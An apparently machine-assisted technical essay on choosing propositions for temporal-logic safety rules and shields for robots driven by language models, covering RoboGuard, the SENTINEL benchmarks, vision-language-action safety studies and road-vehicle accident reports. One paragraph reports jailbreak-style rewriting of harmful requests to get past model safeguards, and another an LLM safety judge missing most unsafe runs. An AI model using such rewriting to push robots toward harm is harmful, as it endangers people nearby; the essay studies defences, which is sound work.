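Seven predicates can still produce a large vocabulary. Each simulated home contained about 105 objects, and *is in* takes two objects, so that predicate alone gives about 105 × 104 = 10,920 possible propositions. An automaton needs to read only the propositions in its rules. Yang and colleagues left open-ended vocabularies to future work.

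*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which builds its vocabulary from the robot's current map. Its designers supply three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. GPT-4o applies these rules to the regions and objects on the map and writes specific ones, such as "never go to region 1". Users can't send instructions to this copy of the model, which makes it harder to manipulate. An automaton checks each plan against the specific rules before the robot carries it out.

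Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in three simulated settings with 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. They used a program to rewrite the requests to get past a language model's own safeguards. RoboGuard reduced the share of these attacks that succeeded from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacking program could also see RoboGuard's map and rules, 5.2% succeeded. The robot could still do all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

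The specific rules depend heavily on the language model's reasoning. In a separate test in the office setting, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the rules, and 12.8% when it wrote them immediately. The remaining failures came from missing or badly written rules. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

A vocabulary for one scene can be very small. One of the maps in the paper has two regions and three objects. If the robot can drive to or survey each region and inspect each object, there are 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 propositions. A site with 200 regions and 1,000 objects would have 1,400. Because the robot performs one action at a time, seven propositions give seven labels for its actions instead of 2⁷ = 128.

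The saving comes from leaving out whatever is not on the map. In one experiment, the researchers told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rules and let the robot explore. When the robot detected somebody, RoboGuard added a rule that kept it away from them. This works if the robot detects people early enough to stop. A shield computed before then could not have planned ahead for a person, because it had no proposition for one. Corsi and colleagues' vehicle avoids this problem by treating everything outside its view as an obstacle. A designer could keep a few propositions in every scene, such as *near* and "the space ahead is unobserved", and let the language model add others but not remove these.

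RoboGuard's propositions also describe only actions and their targets. A rule can forbid driving to a region, but it can't limit the robot's speed there or require it to stay at least 1 m from people. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the robot's dynamics, and suggest a different specification language for those cases.

Changing the vocabulary during a task can also erase the automaton's memory. RoboGuard starts its automaton in the initial state for every proposed plan. Suppose a kitchen robot touches raw meat before any salad is on the map. When the salad appears, the language model adds the rule "after touching raw meat, never touch the salad", but the new automaton has no record that the robot touched the meat. The robot could replay its log through the new automaton before continuing, but only if the log contains the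 original measurements, because the old labels may not include the proposition the new rule needs.

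## How much danger escapes rules written at the level of plans

RoboGuard's rules name only actions and their targets, so an automaton can check a plan before the robot moves. Whether such rules are enough depends on how much physical danger is visible in a plan. A compact vocabulary of facts such as "the oven is on" is adequate only if most dangers depend on such facts, but designers who put measurement first expect many dangers to come from distance, force and timing, which a plan leaves out. The most direct evidence comes from *SENTINEL*, which checks temporal-logic rules at three levels.

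### From the wording of a rule to the movement of a robot

At the semantic level, a checker compares a language model's translation of each rule into temporal logic with a formula that experts prepared. It accepts the translation if no sequence of labels satisfies one formula but not the other. The models had more trouble with conditional rules, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", than with outright prohibitions.

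At the plan level, the model receives a household task and writes a list of subgoals, such as "pan on stove" followed by "stove on". An automated check then compares the list with the rules. The developers sampled five plans for each of 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator that describes a home mainly through the states of objects and the relations between them.

At the execution level, the model's actions run in AI2-THOR, a simulator that models positions and physical interactions. The developers ran five trials on each of 211 tasks. They merged each task's recorded runs into a tree that branches where the runs diverge, and required each safety rule to hold on every branch.

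| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the safest plans of the four, yet only about a third of its runs were safe.

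The two levels used different simulators and different tasks, so the drop in safety from plans to runs does not cleanly isolate the danger that symbols leave out. The choice of tasks alone can make a large difference. In AI2-THOR, an earlier model, GPT-5, was safe in 86.4% of runs on the 120 short tasks and in 10.3% on the 91 long ones. That 76-point difference is more than three times GPT-5.5's 23-point drop from plans to runs. The developers also planted hazards along the robot's route and at its destination, so these runs contained more danger than ordinary housework.

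Some runs are unsafe even when the vocabulary can express the relevant rule, because the robot's route planner takes the shortest path without considering safety. A robot can also achieve a high share of safe runs by doing very little. Gemma-3-27B was safe in 87.6% of the long tasks but completed only 4.8% of them.

### Dangers that arise between two steps of a plan

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In some runs the robot put containers of water next to phones, and water spilled. In others it carried a lit candle past towels and toilet paper. In another it picked up a wine bottle, reached up to open a cabinet and caused a collision. Opening the cabinet first might not have helped, because the open door could have blocked the way to the bottle.

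| Danger | What the plan contains | Predicate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone gets wet | "Kettle on stove" | Distance from the phone to a container of liquid is below 0.5 units |
| Paper or cloth catches fire | "Pick up candle, put it on the counter" | Distance from the candle to the nearest flammable object is below 0.5 m |
| Bottle hits something | "Pick up bottle, open cabinet" | Held object is in the path of the door or the arm |

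Only the bottle clearly needs a new symbol. *SENTINEL*'s general rules already forbid liquids next to electronics and flammable objects next to a burning fire source. But a plan to put the candle on the counter does not mention the towel on the way there. *Next to* becomes true after one step of the plan and false again before the next, just as a person can lean towards the mug robot between two samples. The designer therefore has to give the same proposition a numerical threshold and evaluate it throughout the movement.

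Having the right predicate does not make the robot safe. None of GPT-5's 100 runs across 20 candle tasks was both safe and successful. The developers then added a simple shield that put out the candle whenever a flammable object was visible within a fixed radius. The shield still failed on most of the tasks. The robot could not detect flammable objects outside its camera's view, and the shield did not enforce the other rules, such as those about collisions. It would also defeat the purpose of a task in which somebody wanted the candle for light.

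A microwave shows the opposite case. The developers asked a Franka robot arm to heat corn in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The rule was that the microwave must never be on with metal inside:

G ¬(*microwave on* ∧ *metal inside*).

In the simulated version, a metal spoon replaced the can. The plan that went straight to heating broke the rule both in simulation and on the real arm. The safe plan removed the metal before heating.

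One additional symbol, *metal inside*, was enough because this danger doesn't depend on how the robot moves. The can stays in the microwave until somebody removes it, so a check at each step of the plan is frequent enough. This is only one case, and the instruction explicitly prohibited leaving metal inside. The developers also attribute the agreement between simulation and reality to the shared plan rather than accurate simulated physics. Still, the contrast helps designers judge when checking the plan is enough. A plan can reveal dangers that depend on lasting facts or on the order of actions, such as raw meat before salad, but it is likely to miss those that depend on a distance, a force or a brief moment.

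### Feedback from a checker and from a judge

When the symbols cover a danger, they can also help a robot correct its behaviour. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 controlled the simulated robot and could revise its plan up to three times. It received counterexamples from *SENTINEL*'s checker in one version, and the opinion of a second copy of Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, in the other.

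| Improvement, in percentage points | Checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Safe runs | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Runs both safe and successful | 14.6 | 8.5 |

The judge correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong part as dangerous. The comparison favours the checker because the same rules were used for its feedback and the final scores. The experiment therefore supports using formal rules to correct known dangers, but it can't show how many dangers the rules leave out.

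### Why checking a recorded run is so much cheaper

The checker took an average of 0.05 seconds for 10 rules, 0.24 seconds for 100 and 1.07 seconds for 500, so each additional rule added about 2 milliseconds. The set of 500 included placeholder rules that the developers added for that test. Checking 100 runs took 18 seconds when each was checked separately, but 0.8 seconds when they were merged into a tree, because the checker then processed their common beginnings only once.

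Computing a shield is a much larger problem than checking a recorded run. A checker can give each rule its own small automaton, as with the ten "after p, never q" rules, so checking a run of 1,000 steps against 500 such rules takes 500,000 lookups. A shield also has to cover every action the robot did not take, and the combined automaton for the 500 rules could need 2⁵⁰⁰ states, of which the recorded run visits at most about 1,000.

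A designer can therefore check test runs against a much finer vocabulary than a shield could handle. But the checker finds only violations that occur in those runs. If a robot breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that five independent trials will include no violation. If it breaks the rule in 1% of its runs, the designer needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

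### Evidence from robots without a written plan

Several benchmarks from 2026 test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. There is usually no symbolic plan to check, so the researchers monitor the movement itself. They find many runs that reach the goal unsafely:

- Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, a successor to *SENTINEL* with more detailed physics, trained four models on safe demonstrations. Between 6% and 21% of each model's successful runs still broke a safety rule.
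- Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, report violations in 38% to 56% of successful runs in simulated kitchens. On tabletop tasks, the models that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all runs.
- Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, observed violations in 29% to 42% of kitchen runs. The rate rose from 12% on tasks with a single skill to 60% on the longest tasks.

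Checking only the final state can miss violations that occur during execution, a weakness that *CAPSafe* (2026) points out in some earlier benchmarks. *SafeStage* (2026) divides hazards into those present at the start, those that arise during the movement and those that remain at the end. A plan with suitable symbols could cover many of the hazards at the start or the end, but it contains little information about the movement.

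None of these studies compares its results with a check of plans, so the percentages don't measure what plan-level rules would miss. The studies are more useful as evidence about which distinctions matter. *RedVLA* (2026) describes extending a standard symbolic language for household tasks with predicates for contact force, contact with blades, hard impacts and repeated minor events. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) lists excessive force, closeness to heat, crossing a spatial boundary and actions in the wrong order among its physical hazards. Of these four, an ordinary plan fully shows only the order of actions.

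Huang and colleagues also show that a reasonable set of symbols can hide an accident. Their simplest rule for grasping is that once the robot holds an object, the grasp must stay stable until release. If an object slips out of the gripper and lands on the counter, simple signals can register this as a release, which satisfies the rule. They therefore separate *dropped* from *released*, and count an object as released only if the gripper is opening or something already supports it. Their full system uses 52 propositions for 20 rules.

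Peng and colleagues need only a few propositions per task, such as *dropped*, *upright*, *touched* and *spilled*, but their thresholds matter. *Upright* allows a tilt of up to 45° for ordinary objects on a cluttered table and 15° for a container of liquid. *Spilled* becomes true when a container has lost more than 15% of its simulated liquid, so a mug that lost a tenth of its boiling tea would not count as having spilled.

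Thresholds can matter as much as the choice of symbols. Fan and colleagues scored the same runs again with different limits on contact force:

| Force limit | Safe tabletop runs | Safe kitchen runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 newtons (default) | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 newtons | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The share of safe kitchen runs changed by 50 percentage points even though the propositions stayed the same. Doubling the joint torque limit changed nothing, because no run exceeded even the original limit. Huang and colleagues varied seven thresholds on recordings of human operators, and changing six of them never affected a verdict. A designer can repeat this kind of test on the robot's own runs to find which thresholds need care.

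A check at the end of each plan step would probably miss nearly all of the tabletop force violations, because the typical one lasted one control step, or 50 milliseconds. When Fan and colleagues ignored violations shorter than two control steps, 64% of the tabletop force violations disappeared. Some of the brief violations may be artefacts, however, because the simulator doesn't calculate brief impacts accurately.

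Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real robot runs under twelve matched conditions, with 30 runs of each kind per condition. Success rates in simulation and reality were closely correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Scoring may explain part of the difference, since automata judged the simulated runs and a human operator judged the real ones. Even so, the result suggests that a simulator can reproduce a kind of accident without predicting how often it will happen on a real robot.

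### An experiment with nested vocabularies

To isolate the effect of granularity, researchers would have to change the vocabulary and keep everything else the same. Fan and colleagues come close when they score the same runs again, but they vary thresholds rather than the list of propositions. A fuller experiment could use three vocabularies, each of which contains the previous one:

| Vocabulary | Propositions | Examples for the mug robot |
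|---|---|---|
| Plan facts | States of objects and relations between them | *holding*, *mug open*, *tea hot* |
| Plan facts and geometry | The above, plus distance and contact | *near*, *mug touches person* |
| Plan facts, geometry and dynamics | The above, plus speed, tilt and force | *fast*, *mug tilted*, *grip too strong* |

The experiment would have four steps:

1. Record several thousand runs of the same tasks in one simulator with detailed physics, and save the complete state at every moment.
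2. Decide which runs were harmful without using any of the three vocabularies. One option is a damage score like that of OopsieVerse, a benchmark which, as Fan and colleagues explain, converts forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids into damage to objects. Injuries to people would need a separate measure.
3. Label every run with each vocabulary, once at the end of each plan step and once at every simulator step. This gives six versions of the same run and separates the effect of timing from the effect of extra symbols.
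4. Ask several people to write rules for each version, using half of the runs. Then count missed harms and false alarms on the other half.

The second half of the runs is essential because, with many propositions and 20 labels per second, almost every run has a unique label word, even if the extra propositions are unrelated to harm.

Researchers should also vary the thresholds for each vocabulary. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), the task success rate was 60.4% with a predicate that combined conditions at both battery terminals, compared with 37.0% with a single forbidden zone across the gap. But most of this apparent advantage came from the choice of safety margin, since the different types of predicate offered similar trade-offs between success and danger when the researchers varied the margin of each.

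A fair comparison would therefore count the harms each vocabulary misses at the same rate of false alarms. If plan facts checked at every simulator step catch nearly as many harms as the largest vocabulary, a compact vocabulary is enough and the main problem is timing. If the number of missed harms falls substantially only when distance or force is added, designers need those measurements. The researchers could then compute a shield from each vocabulary, run the tasks again, and record the size of the product and the share of tasks the robot still completes.

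## What to change when a rule misses a danger that occurred

Designers can compare vocabularies by experiment before a robot goes into use. After an accident, the designer knows which run went wrong and has to decide what to change. Adding a proposition, the obvious change, won't help if the cause was a dirty sensor or weak brakes. People disagree about whether such revisions can follow a method or depend on judgement every time. Designers can do much of the revision by working through a fixed order of questions, because they can answer most of them from the log of the run.

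### Four questions about the run

1. Was a label wrong? Compare the logged labels with video or an independent measurement. If *near* was false while a person stood 0.8 m away, repair the sensor or the classifier.
2. Did the automaton reject the run, but too late to prevent the harm? The rule then covers the danger already. Widen a margin, sample more often or give the robot a stronger intervention.
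3. Did the robot or its surroundings make a move that the model excludes? Add the move to the abstraction and compute the shield again.
4. If none of these applies, does any useful, harmless run begin with the same labels as the accident up to the moment of harm? If not, tighten the rule so that it rejects this sequence. If so, the accident was a hidden hazard, so add a predicate that separates the two runs.

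The order matters because a wrong label makes the logged label word useless for the later questions. Since an accident can have several causes, the designer should correct the first one, replay the run and continue down the list.

The first three questions can be answered by comparing the log with something definite. The fourth needs judgement, because somebody has to decide which runs are harmless and useful enough to protect. A computer can search the logs for matching label words, but that search would miss anything the robot later needs to do for the first time.

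### The spilled tea

Suppose the mug robot is carrying tea at medium speed when somebody walks towards it. The log contains three steps:

| Step | Distance | Speed | Label | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 m | medium | {fast} | brake, keep |
| 2 | 1.6 m | medium | {fast} | brake |
| 3 | 0.8 m | slow | {near} | brake, keep |

Between the second and third steps the robot brakes sharply, and hot tea splashes onto the person. The robot has obeyed its rule throughout. At the second step the shield allowed it only to brake, so the shield helped cause the scald.

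The labels match the measurements, and the automaton never left *ok*. The distance shrank by 0.8 m per step and the speed changed by one level, both of which the model allows. Only the fourth question remains. The robot brakes in front of people every day with an empty mug, and those runs have the same label word as this one, so the designer needs a new predicate to distinguish them.

If the robot had carried only hot tea, the designer could instead have kept the vocabulary and added the rule G(fast → X ¬near), where X means "at the next step". This rule forbids anyone from being near the robot one step after it moves fast.

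### Choosing the new proposition

Suppose the designer re-enacts the accident four times with a dummy, which gives five harmful runs including the accident itself, and finds 40 harmless runs with the same label word. A candidate predicate has to distinguish each harmful run from each harmless one, which makes 5 × 40 = 200 pairs. The product had 8 states before the change.

| Candidate | Pairs still merged | Warning before the spill | Sensor | Product states |
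|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hot*: the robot is carrying an open container of hot liquid | 0 | since the pick-up | new infrared thermometer | 15 |
| *heavy*: the mug weighs more than an empty one | 50 | since the pick-up | existing force sensor | 15 |
| *hard braking* | 150 | a fraction of a second | existing accelerometer | 12 |
| *spilled* | 0 | none | new camera | 8 |

*Spilled* separates the runs perfectly and adds no states, because every state with spilled tea merges into *broken*. But it becomes true only when the tea is already on the person. *Hard braking* becomes true almost as late, and the robot braked just as hard in 30 of the harmless runs. The designer chooses *hot*, with *heavy* as a reasonable fallback if the thermometer is too expensive. *Heavy* covers every full mug of tea but also slows the robot down when it carries cold milk, as it did in ten of the harmless runs.

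### The new rule and its size

Tests with cold water show that the mug spills when the robot brakes from medium or full speed, but not when it brakes from slow. The new rule is therefore

G((hot ∧ fast) → X ¬near).

The automaton doesn't need a proposition for braking, because the old rule already forbids the robot to be fast near a person. If the robot was fast at one step and is near a person at the next, it must have braked in between.

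The vocabulary grows from two propositions to three and the alphabet from four labels to eight. The automaton needs a third state, *hurrying*, which records that the last label contained both *hot* and *fast*. The abstraction grows from 9 cells to 18, which gives 18 × 3 = 54 pairs of a cell and an automaton state. But the current cell determines whether the automaton is in *ok* or *hurrying*, so only 14 pairs without a violation remain, plus *broken*.

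The shield computed from these 15 states is too restrictive. With tea on board, medium speed in the middle band is now a lost position, because the person may come near in the next step whether or not the robot brakes. The robot can't speed up in the far band either, because somebody could enter the middle band during the same step, so it carries tea slowly even when the house is empty.

The far band is too coarse, but the designer can split it at 3 m without adding a proposition. The product then has 21 states. The robot may carry tea at medium speed as long as nobody is within 3 m, and it must brake once somebody comes that close.

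### What carries over and what needs checking again

After adding a predicate, a designer can still express every old rule. For every transition that the old automaton makes on a label such as {near}, the new one makes the same transition on both {near} and {near, hot}, so it gives the same verdict as the old one on every run. This holds only if the old predicates keep their definitions, because moving the threshold for *near* changes the meaning of every rule that mentions it. When the Sterela engineers split "obstacle" into low and high, they could still have written the old proposition as "low or high".

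The shield doesn't carry over so easily. The designer has to check four things:

- *Transitions.* The model needs to describe how *hot* can change. The calculation above assumes that people fill the mug only while the robot stays slow. If somebody can put a full mug on the robot as it pulls away, the model lacks a dangerous move.
- *Conflicts.* Suppose the designer keeps the old shield and merely blocks any action that could break the new rule at the next step. At medium speed in the middle band, the old shield permits only braking and the new check forbids it. The designer has to solve the game again with both rules.
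- *Permissiveness.* The robot that carried tea slowly through an empty house would have passed every safety check.
- *Old runs.* The designer should replay earlier accidents and harmless runs through the new automaton. The old logs contain no temperatures, so where the contents are unknown, *hot* should count as true, which is the stricter label.

In the replay, the accident has the labels {hot, fast}, {hot, fast}, {hot, near}, and the automaton rejects it at the third step. This confirms that the rule covers the accident, but the designer needs a simulation to check whether the robot would have avoided it. In the model, the new shield makes the robot brake at 2.4 m, so it is already slow at 1.6 m and doesn't have to brake from a fast speed when the person comes near.

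### When the world leaves the model

A shield can behave badly after the kind of move described in the third question. In the original construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot wins the game as soon as its surroundings make a move that the abstraction excludes. They merge all such situations into a "paradise state", from which the robot can no longer lose. If these moves counted against the robot instead, the opponent could make one at any time, and no shield would exist.

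A shield that has reached the paradise state permits every action from then on. Suppose somebody comes out from behind a door, and the measured distance falls from 2.5 m to 0.8 m in one step. The model allows a change of at most 1 m per step, so this move puts the shield in the paradise state, and it would let the robot drive at full speed beside that person. A designer should add a separate response to such moves, for example one that stops the robot, records the move and restarts the shield from the current state.

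Sometimes the shield can't detect the departure in time. For example, the water tank's limit of 93 litres is based on an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, the level could rise by 9 litres before the valve may close again, to 102 litres in a tank that holds 100. The correct limit would then be 90 litres.

A designer can correct such a model by hand, or let a program learn it. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without any model and build one while the robot learns:

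1. The program records each run as a sequence of inputs and outputs. The inputs are the robot's actions and the moves of its surroundings, and the outputs include undesired events.
2. It arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch.
3. It merges points in the tree that appear to have the same future. This turns the tree into a finite machine that also makes predictions about sequences nobody has tried.
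4. It computes a shield from this machine, and updates both regularly as new runs arrive.

The standard algorithm for the third step, RPNI, merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. With little data, it often classified safe actions as unsafe, which blocked exploration that the learner needed. Waga and colleagues merge points only when a long recorded example supports their similarity, and their shield permits actions it has no data about. In their experiments, this significantly reduced undesired events during training.

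Dynamic shielding doesn't provide the guarantee of a shield built from a sound model, because the first accident of each kind can still happen. It also can't supply a missing predicate. The learning algorithm assumes that the same inputs always produce the same output, but in the tea example the same sequence of moves caused a spill when the mug was full and none when it was empty. Such a contradiction in the data is a sign that the fourth question applies.

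### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Some of the best-documented accidents on which to try the four questions involve road vehicles. None of the three companies below is known to use temporal-logic shields, so their accidents can test the diagnosis but not the shields.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigators, names the distracted human operator as the probable cause. It also reconstructs how the software classified the pedestrian:

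| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
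| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so the label was wrong throughout. Each new classification also erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software repeatedly treated a moving person as a stationary object. Even a correct label might not have been enough to predict her crossing, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

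The response also came too late. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had built in a one-second delay before any braking to avoid false alarms. Braking at 2.6 seconds before impact could have worked, because the car was still about 50 m away and could have stopped in roughly 42 m within the software's normal braking limits.

Uber's new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and braked without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation is good evidence that the changes would have worked in this accident, but much weaker evidence that they work on other roads. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh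 at up to 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m.

According to a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, released by Cruise (2024), the software classified each collision by the kind of object and by whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. It should have classified this one as frontal, which would have triggered an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, which triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software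 did not recognise this because of an error in its map, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A finer list of objects would not have helped. When choosing its response, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, a coarse category that erred on the side of caution. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's unsteady recognition of her as a pedestrian played no part in the decision to pull over. The location categories were less cautious, because they included neither "under the car" nor "unknown".

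The answer to the first question is again yes, but correcting the label is not enough. A person hit from the side may be standing clear of the car or trapped beneath it. Pulling over is useful in the first case and terrible in the second, so the vocabulary needs a predicate that distinguishes them.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect more narrowly, as one that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It says that updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. When Cruise filed the report, it had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet, so the report can't show whether the update worked in driverless service.

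In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) recommends a broader rule that a car should not move after a collision until the location of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone under the car. The software had tracked the pedestrian before the impact and then lost her, which Koopman compares to forgetting that she existed. A safety automaton could record that somebody was nearby and is now unaccounted for. Waiting would have caused little delay, since remote staff connected to the car within five seconds.

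### Waymo's recalls, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's robotaxis provide a longer test because they kept driving after each fix. In the autumn of 2025, some of them stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused the problem until a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars then sometimes concluded that they were blocking the bus, and the instruction to get out of its way overrode the instruction to wait. A change to how the software computes a label can therefore expose a conflict between rules that have not changed.

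A car doesn't need to pass a school bus whose signals are on to do anything useful, so tightening the rule was the right change here. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise waiting.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. One on 12 January 2026 looked similar from the roadside but had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the order of the rules could not correct the agent's wrong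 label.

In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo completed the update.

Two further recalls followed in 2026. In April, a car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and did not stop. The car had labelled the water correctly, but its response was too weak. A rule to stop at all such water might strand cars at harmless puddles, so a good rule may need a predicate for depth. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different kind of temporary remedy, which was to keep cars away from fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

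The other recall concerned closed freeways. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise construction zones, prioritising other hazards, or both. The June update addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they were unsure whether they were in a construction zone.

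This fix apparently did not cover every closure. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### The danger of one narrow symbol per accident

An engineer who adds a proposition after each accident may end up with a long list of past events. After the spill, "carrying tea" would have separated the logged runs as well as *hot* does. But the next accident might involve soup, and the one after that hot oil. Each proposition could double the alphabet again, and none would protect anyone from a different hot liquid.

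The designer can name the property that caused the harm, then test the predicate on cases that haven't happened yet. For example, the designer can widen "tea" to "hot drinks" and then to "hot liquids", stopping when the predicate begins to block useful, harmless runs. "Any liquid" would be too broad for a household that wants its cold milk quickly. Koopman warns developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable replace methodical safety engineering. Collisions unlike Cruise's 2023 crash could also leave a person where the sensors can't detect them, though Cruise's chief executive called that crash an extremely rare "edge case".

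Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for both school buses and police officers, although the technical causes may differ. A single broader proposition, *told to stop*, could cover a bus, an officer and a road worker with a sign. The rule would require a car that has stopped for such a signal to stay where it is until the signal ends. This takes one bit of memory, however many kinds of signal there are.

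A designer can also shorten a vocabulary that has grown too long. If two labels lead to the same next state from every state of every automaton, no rule depends on the difference between them, and a computer can find such labels. For example, if *hot tea* and *hot soup* appear in the rules only as "hot tea or hot soup", the designer can replace them with one proposition without changing what the rules allow.

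Broad symbols make the rules shorter but leave more work to the software that computes the labels. That software still has to recognise the bus, the officer and the sign separately, and the January incident in Austin shows that even a person can get this wrong. The designer should therefore log the individual detections behind *told to stop*, so that investigators can still answer the first question after the next accident.
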